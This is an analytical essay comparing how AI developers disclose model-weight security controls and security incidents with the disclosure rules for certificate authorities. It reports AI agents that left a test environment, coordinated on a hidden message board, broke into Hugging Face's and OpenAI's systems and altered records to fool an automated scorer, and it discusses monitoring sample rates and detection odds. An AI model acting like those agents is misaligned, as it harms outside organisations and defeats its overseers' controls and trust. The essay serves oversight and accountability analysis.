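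Seven months later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained how the two-person rule for authorising access works. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission later expires automatically. The paper doesn't specify how long a permission lasts, how many employees may request one, or whether the second person can be a close colleague.

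Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected to eventually reach a point where a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which suggests that it had not reached that point in May 2025. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some of its controls had exceptions. Mozilla expects a CA to explain when it may make important exceptions and who can approve them, and Anthropic explained neither.

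The same report includes information that a CPS would not normally contain. Anthropic said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% it had expected in its standard. It required partners that host its models to have "equivalent" controls and named nine such controls, including audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic did not list the suggestions.

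### The 2026 risk reports

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, committed Anthropic to regular risk reports covering all its models. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes ten security controls for the weights in an appendix of about two pages. Several were already familiar, including the second approver and the limits on outgoing data. Others restrict where and how staff can use their access. Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, the only time limit on the list.

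These statements describe what Anthropic does, but it has not clearly promised to keep doing it. Anthropic said that earlier versions of its policy set both broad goals and specific lists of required controls, and that it found the lists "overly rigid". If it stopped requiring hourly logins next month, it could still argue that it was meeting the broad goal. A CA that dropped a practice described in its CPS would have to change the document or report an incident.

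Anthropic's concern about rigidity is reasonable, because a company that has promised a particular tool may have to keep using it after a better one appears. But CAs can still change their practices, because each version of a CPS binds them only while it is in force.

Anthropic also withheld part of the February account. It redacted some of a footnote about the second-approver rule and removed the entire preceding appendix. It gave public safety as the reason for both.

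The August report is 186 pages long and again lists ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a post on a security blog. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. A reader with no other information would have to assume a 60% chance that any given control has a redacted caveat. Anthropic was right to reveal that the caveats exist, since ten unqualified statements would have been misleading. But it could probably have marked the six controls without explaining their weaknesses, as it did for the second-approver rule in February.

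Anthropic still did not intend its ASL-3 protections to stop sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers with new methods of attack. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights against them. It also expected protecting weights to become harder, because new computing sites vary in how mature their security is, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences, and blocking other ways of getting at a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

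*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, considered these protections inadequate. Anthropic had disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than anything it had released, and thezvi thought the theft of this model would be extremely bad. Thezvi was criticizing Anthropic's security rather than its disclosure. Anthropic had itself provided the evidence for this criticism by stating which attackers it could not stop.

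### Who checks the redactions

Anthropic redacts text from its risk reports if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse. Anthropic explained in 2026 that it also redacts text that would reveal business secrets without benefiting the public enough to justify the loss. Mozilla's exemption for CAs covers only security, so a CA could not shorten its CPS to protect business secrets.

Anthropic also does more than Mozilla asks of CAs, whose readers have no one to review redactions for them. It shows the redacted text to an internal team that tests the report's arguments, and it has asked outside reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, did this for a pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025).

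METR's later work is not an audit of the weight controls. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's argument about AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. They relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. A CA's auditor, by contrast, inspects evidence of the controls, and the CA must publish the auditor's statement even if it is unfavourable.

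### Exact figures about AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work on Anthropic's internal systems. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. Anthropic has published much more precise information about how it monitors its AI agents than about which employees can access the weights.

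In February, Anthropic said that for more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands its coding agent produced. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Software filtered these further, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts. Anthropic also published test results, including that the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks.

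The August figures were more detailed. ai.rud.is reproduced a table in which the share of traffic Anthropic monitors ranges from 100%, for some common uses of agents, to 0.02%. The rate was 0.2% for one category of internal traffic in which agents use tools. If the monitor picks actions independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of examining at least one action in a series of 100. Anthropic omitted specific ways to evade the monitoring from the public version, partly to keep them out of the data used to train future models.

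These rates are explicit and bounded, and an auditor could check them against the system's records. An intruder can also use them to estimate the chance of being caught. Anthropic probably published them because its argument that the risk is low depends on them. Its accounts of weight security don't include how often it reviews the list of people who may request the weights, though publishing that interval would help a thief much less.

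### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have generally published shorter statements. They revise their frameworks often, so each statement here describes the company's position on the date given.

OpenAI came closest to Anthropic's approach in a June 2024 account of the security of its research systems. OpenAI said access to the storage holding its research models' weights required approval from more than one party, and that its research network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. It did not say how many approvals it required or how long access lasted.

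The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links a model's dangerous capabilities to security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The levels range from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states, and they give readers a common standard, much as the Baseline Requirements do for CAs. But readers who know the recommended level still don't know which controls the company uses to reach it. The same gap led Mozilla to tighten its rules for CPSs.

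In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to limit access to a model to a "small number of experts" if it reached the company's critical risk level. Meta has also released the weights of many models for anyone to download, so the question of who has access to those models no longer arises. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. The statement leaves out the controls that are supposed to achieve this.

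### Measuring the statements against the rules for a CPS

Mozilla requires CAs to describe their most important practices in explicit, bounded and verifiable terms. Applying the same test to AI developers' statements shows which ones an outsider could use. In the table, a statement is "verifiable" if an independent auditor with access to the company's records could check it.

| Statement | Explicit | Bounded | Verifiable |
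|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: a second person must approve each request for access to the weights, and the permission expires | Yes | Partly. The number of people is clear, but there is no time limit | Yes, from approval records |
| Anthropic, February 2026: privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Yes | Yes | Yes, from system settings and logs |
| Anthropic, May 2025: partners must have equivalent security controls | Partly. It names the types of control | No. "Equivalent" has no stated measure | Partly |
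| OpenAI, June 2024: access to stored research weights needs approval from more than one party | Yes | Partly. It gives a minimum of two but no duration | Yes, from approval records |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: recommended security rises to set RAND levels as capabilities grow | Partly. It gives the level but not the controls | Partly | Partly, if the auditor can interpret the level |
| Meta, February 2025: only a small number of experts may have access to a critical-risk model | Yes | No | No, without a number |
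| xAI, August 2025: security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker | No | Partly. It identifies a type of attacker | No |

Anthropic's statement about hourly logins is the only one that passes all three parts. It would fit into a CPS almost unchanged, and publishing it is harmless because a thief who knows about the limit still has to steal or renew a login every hour.

None of the seven statements gives the number of people who can access the weights. An exact figure may change every week, but a developer could publish an upper limit, such as "no more than 40 employees hold standing access". The statements also include no deadline for removing access when someone leaves. The former administrator at Entrust kept a permission for 34 days, and outsiders could recognise this as a failure because the CA/Browser Forum's rules allow only 24 hours.

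Information about third-party sites is also incomplete. In February Anthropic listed the platforms on which it offers each group of models. Its main commercial models run on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, and a version for national security customers runs on Amazon's classified clouds. Readers can't tell how many data centres hold the weights or which sites an independent auditor has visited. A CA's audit statement includes both, even when it identifies the sites only as "Facility 1" and "Facility 2".

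Anthropic keeps a good history of its policy. By May 2026 its page linked to eight versions, with marked changes for four of them. Changes to the controls are harder to follow because Anthropic describes them in separate reports, each organised differently. The February 2026 appendix omits the share of staff working in security and the requirements for partners, both of which were in the May 2025 report. Someone comparing the two can't tell whether Anthropic changed its practice or only stopped describing it.

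### A dispute over who counts as an insider

A public argument about Anthropic's ASL-3 standard depends largely on one undefined word. The standard lists the attackers Anthropic intends to stop, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. Attackers outside the standard include state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

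The policy originally excluded only one group of insiders explicitly, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It described the change as a minor revision.

The new footnote, which Anthropic reprinted in its May 2025 report, defines a sophisticated insider by access instead of skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. It therefore includes a careless engineer who can request access and excludes a brilliant hacker in the sales department. The amendment was short but substantive, because after it Anthropic's standard no longer covered an engineer who stole the weights for money.

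Anthropic still has some defence against such an engineer, since the second-approver rule exists largely to stop one person with access from acting alone. But it has declined to promise that this and its other controls are enough. The exclusion can also produce odd results, because the standard would cover theft by a criminal gang that hijacked the engineer's account but not theft of the same files by the engineer.

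In November 2025 a critic argued on an internet forum that Anthropic was probably breaking the standard even after the amendment. The argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Claude runs in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights must be present there.
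3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

The critic objected that Anthropic had made a promise it probably could not keep, which would make its other promises less useful. The critic did not think Anthropic was reckless to use the three companies' data centres. The critic also did not expect such a theft, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the next year at about 6%.

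One of Anthropic's security executives replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions, but would not discuss particular partnerships. Another member of staff replied that the amendment had excluded this threat from the standard, since people with authorised access at a partner company could be insiders too.

The critic answered that everyone they had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. The policy partly supports that reading, because the footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees". It also refers to access to systems that process the weights, which could describe many data-centre workers who are not permitted to access the weights themselves. The critic estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people and the narrow one 50 to 100.

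The second member of staff clarified that they had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and did not know why the footnote referred to systems. On this view, the standard still covered a partner's employee who could reach the machines but had no authorised access, and the staff member believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people. Anthropic's defence therefore no longer depended on the amendment excluding most data-centre staff, but it did depend on its partners' controls working.

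Another participant pointed out that a well-designed cloud system can prevent even its own operators from reading customers' data. Amazon has built hardware to do this, and an outside security firm examined the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist such attacks.

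Outsiders could establish from the text alone that the standard covered corporate espionage, that it made no explicit exception for cloud providers, and that the amendment had narrowed its coverage of insiders. They could also show that the wording about systems did not match at least one staff member's understanding of it. They could not establish whether Anthropic was breaking the standard without knowing who had authorised access at each partner, what protected the weights while a machine was using them, and whether anyone had tested those protections against someone with physical access to the machine.

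Anthropic could have added a sentence saying whether a partner's staff count as insiders, which would have made the definition clear without helping anyone steal the weights. The staff member who gave the clarification offered to argue for clearer wording in the next version. But in the weight-security appendix of its February 2026 report, Anthropic repeated the definition based on access to systems and still didn't mention partners' employees.

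Anthropic's staff were not obliged to answer the critic. The security executive had created an account just to make one reply, and the other staff member stopped when they preferred not to continue. A CA, by contrast, has seven days to respond to each question on an incident report, and a root program can follow up if it doesn't.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California has the most direct legal requirement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main publishing duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted, the law requires these developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised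 modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

The law therefore requires a developer to address insiders, including those that Anthropic leaves out of its ASL-3 standard. It doesn't require the developer to stop them, or to state how many people have access. A short general description might be enough to comply. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it.

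SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which gives published commitments some of the force of a CPS. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. As with CAs, the threat of enforcement gives developers a reason to write vaguely, and California has no equivalent of Mozilla's ban on words such as "periodically".

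A developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This permission is broader than Mozilla's because it covers trade secrets. But the duty to explain redactions is stricter, because a CA may omit a dangerous detail from its CPS without marking the gap.

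These rules do not necessarily govern Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic says the reports may meet some legal requirements, but that it addresses the rest, including SB 53's definitions, in separate documents. The risk reports describe the controls in the most detail, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out which promises are legally enforceable.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and both laws require large developers to publish a framework. Developers will probably be able to use much the same text in both states.

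The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must define a security goal that specifies which attackers, including insiders, their protections are meant to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. METR (2025) provides a sample framework for an imaginary developer that others can freely copy or adapt, based mainly on the same chapter.

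Under the code, developers give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. They have to publish a summary only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore ask who counts as an insider at a cloud provider and see the full answer without the public necessarily learning of the question.

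## How AI developers report security lapses

An AI developer that finds a failure in its own security usually decides for itself whether to tell the public, when, and in how much detail. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a long account of serious failures in 2026. Both accounts describe controls that had been failing for weeks or months, so they show how a developer might report a lapse in its controls on access to model weights, though neither describes a theft of weights.

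A certificate authority (CA) in the same position would have 72 hours to make a first public disclosure and another 14 days to publish a full report using the CCADB's template. These rules do not bind AI developers, but outsiders can use them as a standard for judging a developer's disclosure.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 covers events up to 15 July. Its most serious admission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, is that the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 until April 2026. These classifiers are programs that check conversations and stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. About 50,000 people had access to the models without them and produced around 133 million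 exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop someone who wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have found work with a vendor as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

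Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the affected period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from organised red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

These figures are much better evidence than an assurance alone, and they let outsiders see the limits of the search. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. This matters because Anthropic itself had identified red-teaming as a job that an attacker could take. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task.

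The report was slow by a CA's standards. Even if Anthropic discovered the gap on the last day of April, it took 106 days to publish the report. It needed time to search the transcripts, but it could have given notice earlier without helping an attacker because it had already turned the filters on. The publishing schedule probably explains more of the delay. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company issues risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic could therefore take half a year to report a lapse that it discovers just after issuing one.

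### Contractors who obtained a key

The August report also describes a failure of access control on the same platforms. In April 2026, a tip from an outsider led Anthropic to discover misuse by a few contractors who labelled data for it through vendors. A security flaw had let them obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models that their work did not involve, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

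Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

The contractors could therefore send questions to the models but not copy them, and Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the key. The case still helps in judging how a developer would report a lapse in weight access, because readers would want the same facts: who got in, how, for how long and what they reached. Anthropic's answers are reasonably clear but imprecise. It says "a few" contractors had access for "several weeks", whereas Entrust gave the exact dates when its former administrator left and when staff found the leftover permission. A CA would also have to label this incident "Third Party Reported", so readers would know that an outsider noticed the misuse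 before Anthropic did.

### Correcting earlier reports

Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were still off. It has since admitted that the report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery gave it reason to think other, similar problems were more likely.

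This correction follows the CCADB guidelines for a CA that has published a wrong figure. Anthropic stated the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change. To protect its reputation, it could have applied the new rating only from August onwards, and few readers would have noticed.

Anthropic corrected a different disclosure a few weeks later. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic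 said it had relied on an automated search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

That is a good reason to publish an incomplete count, and the CCADB has separate preliminary and full reports to allow this. The missed transcripts are also a reason to be cautious about the contractor platforms, where Anthropic again used a model to search a very large number of conversations.

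### The incident nobody outside can read

Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from the August report. Outsiders know about it mainly because Anthropic asked an instance of its model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report's section on misalignment, and published the review. The model spent 24 minutes on the review and could read internal messages, documents and code. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One was that the section left out the redacted incident, which the model considered among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned. The model wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

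Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report with the redaction in place. It deserves credit for printing criticism it could have deleted. But a review by the company's own model is weak protection against excessive redaction, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, set its task and decided what to do with its answer.

An outside reviewer would be a stronger check. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked from the internal version of the report, though with less access than Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request an outside review of the whole report, but it had not done so. The commentator thezvi thought it should next time, but was grateful for how much Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily, assuming it was not silently omitting the worst.

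Mozilla would not let a CA redact an incident completely, because a CA must publish a report even after filing a secure bug. Anthropic showed in October that it could write this kind of report. It described four types of unintended behaviour by its models, some of it on US government websites, but withheld the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House. The fully redacted incident may be harder to disguise, but Anthropic could at least have published its date, its general type and whether the danger had passed.

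### OpenAI's first notice

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models left their isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass.

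OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The notice met the CCADB's 72-hour deadline, counting from the alert. It also went well beyond the three fields of a preliminary CA report by identifying the models, explaining the purpose of the test and listing the steps OpenAI was taking.

The notice was still flattering. Its title said that the two companies had partnered to address an incident, whereas CAs name the failure in the titles of their reports. It credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

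OpenAI initially gave no date for a full account. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report after its review, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points of findings to the notice, including that its models had used accounts on four other services. On 29 July OpenAI named its outside reviewers, and Hugging Face published its own technical report. According to Fortune (2026), the Hugging Face report supplied evidence for OpenAI's claim that the models had only been trying to solve the test.

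In a bullet point about model weights, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found and shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family of models. The update of 29 July did not mention this, and readers learned of it four weeks later. The statement about the main model may have been accurate, but the discovery suggests that OpenAI did not yet have a complete list of where related weights were in use.

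### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice, whereas a CA would have had 14 days. OpenAI used the extra time to give a much more candid account, which described several occasions when staff had seen part of the problem before the models reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not know about the message board |
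| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the cyberattack test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of a software service inside the research network | Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July |
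| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the same service | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

Agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

Whether OpenAI's first notice was prompt therefore depends on the date from which the delay is counted. The notice came two days after the alert of 19 July, but 16 days after staff found the compromised service and 24 days after responders traced suspicious activity to the message board. The CCADB's deadline runs from when the CA becomes aware of an incident, and a CA could hardly claim it was unaware just because the staff who knew hadn't told their managers.

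Mozilla's rule on private reports would have applied even more clearly. A CA that finds an intruder with administrator control of an important system has to tell Mozilla within 24 hours. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to notify an overseer by 6 July, five days before its models entered Hugging Face. It did warn the maker of the compromised software that day, but nobody outside the company was responsible for asking whether the tests were safe to restart. An overseer might have missed the danger too, but OpenAI would at least have had to write down what it knew, which might have alerted its leaders to the message board.

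### What reporters and researchers found missing

WIRED wrote that the technical report raised more questions than it answered. OpenAI did not explain why employees who knew about the message board had not alerted the executives responsible for security. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated the sentence about hindsight. WIRED also wanted to know why an alert about the failing service came a day after it went down, why certain safeguards had failed, and whether mistakes by outside infrastructure providers had contributed.

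The unanswered question about escalation is the most damaging because it concerns the cause. The CCADB template calls for an explanation of why nobody detected each contributing factor earlier. In OpenAI's case somebody did detect one, so the company has to explain how it passes on warnings. OpenAI said it was still reviewing this, which is acceptable in a preliminary report but weak in a final one.

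Other omissions matter less. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the models, and that its report contained no code and was less technical than Hugging Face's. The instructions would help readers judge whether OpenAI had pushed the models towards cheating. Code would mostly help specialists and, in some cases, attackers. Forlini also said the messages the agents had left for each other were missing, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, quotes several of them.

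The technical report does well on some of the template's other fields. Its timeline gives times to the minute and begins on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led to the discovery. Like Entrust's report, it contains a small mismatch. The main text starts on 8 May, but the timeline records agents writing a file to the same service 18 days earlier.

OpenAI's plan of action is less complete. OpenAI set some goals that an auditor could check, such as notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. But none of the items on monitoring, alignment or incident response has a due date, and OpenAI says many are still in development. A CA has to give a date for each action and report any delay. OpenAI's summary also lists "further controlling access to model weights"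 among its improvements, but does not specify who will lose access or when.

### Who checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI had more outside help than most CAs do. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's findings about what the models had done. Outside lawyers hired CrowdStrike, which is common in the United States and can help a company keep an expert's work confidential. The public therefore has OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed.

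METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators reported working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's. Forlini reported that the investigators had received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and had identified about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

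Their review covered events from 26 June to 13 July, and the transcripts focused on the last week of that period. It did not cover 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The podcaster Dwarkesh pointed out this gap and considered the intrusion into OpenAI even more concerning than the one into Hugging Face.

On model weights, Dwarkesh is right. During that intrusion the agents read 956 secrets from a store of internal credentials. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products, but it did not mention weights in that assurance. It could have covered them in one more sentence, stating whether any of those credentials could have given access to a system that held weights and what the logs showed. This would not have helped an attacker, provided OpenAI had already replaced the credentials.

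### The two disclosures against the CCADB template

| CCADB requirement | Anthropic's contractor platforms | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure within 72 hours | Risk report at least 106 days after the company learned of the problems | 2 days after the final alert, 16 days after staff found the compromised service |
| Full report within 14 days of the first disclosure | The risk report served as the full report | 36 days |
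| Scale of the impact | 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges without filters; "a few" contractors with the key | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private code repositories copied |
| Timeline | Mostly by month | To the minute |
| Cause | An internal setting disabled the filters and the logging | Detailed on the models' behaviour, weak on why warnings went no further |
| Outside check | METR reviewed a different section of the report | METR and Redwood reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, but not the later intrusion into OpenAI |

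OpenAI's disclosure followed the template much more closely than Anthropic's, but OpenAI had less choice about whether to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so the public might have learned of OpenAI's role anyway. No outside victim would have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off. Anthropic's disclosure was slower and less exact but more clearly voluntary, and punishing such a disclosure more heavily than silence would discourage others.

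Unlike a CA, an AI developer has no duty to answer questions about its reports, even from a member of Congress. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent Anthropic questions about its three incidents of unauthorised access and noted that the company had not released the relevant logs. One question was whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question, and asked it again. It was a good question, because OpenAI's most important admission had been about this kind of early sign.

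State officials can compel answers. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena. But subpoenas are slow, and the public may never see the answers.

### Known lapses in access to weights

Unauthorised people have obtained model weights at least twice. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In a short statement to journalists, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and defended its way of releasing the model.

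In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed on social media that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He did not explain in the post what the customer had been allowed to do with the files or what Mistral would change.

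In both cases the weights leaked after the developer had given copies to outsiders, and the leak was visible to anyone. A thief who kept the files private would leave much less evidence. Companies may also not disclose a break-in. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had read messages on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public. The small number of known leaks is therefore poor evidence that lapses are rare.

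Anthropic's August report may include a relevant near miss. thezvi's list of the report's admissions includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If those resources included model weights, the agents' access would be a lapse even if they never used it, just as Entrust's leftover permission was an incident although nobody had used it.

### What the incident laws require

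California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have written incident-reporting rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically.

Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike the duty to publish a framework, the duty to report also applies to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of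 a model. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. From 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

New York's deadline is shorter. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she announced that developers would have to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them. Arnold and Llerena also criticise the limits some state laws place on sharing what companies report about their internal use of AI, arguing that information relevant to national security is of little use if it stays in a state agency in Illinois.

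The European Union's code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, which must protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share such information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

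### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside the state laws. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

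In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody had reported whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the condition about the test was arguably met, since OpenAI had meant to measure the models' hacking skills, not to attack a real company. They considered the increased risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet, because the attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

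The August reports strengthen the case that the law applied. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had worked on altering records of their actions so that the test's automated scorer would accept their answers as legitimate. This looks like deception, although OpenAI could reply that misleading a scorer is different from subverting the company's controls. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which makes it harder to argue that the attack revealed no greater risk.

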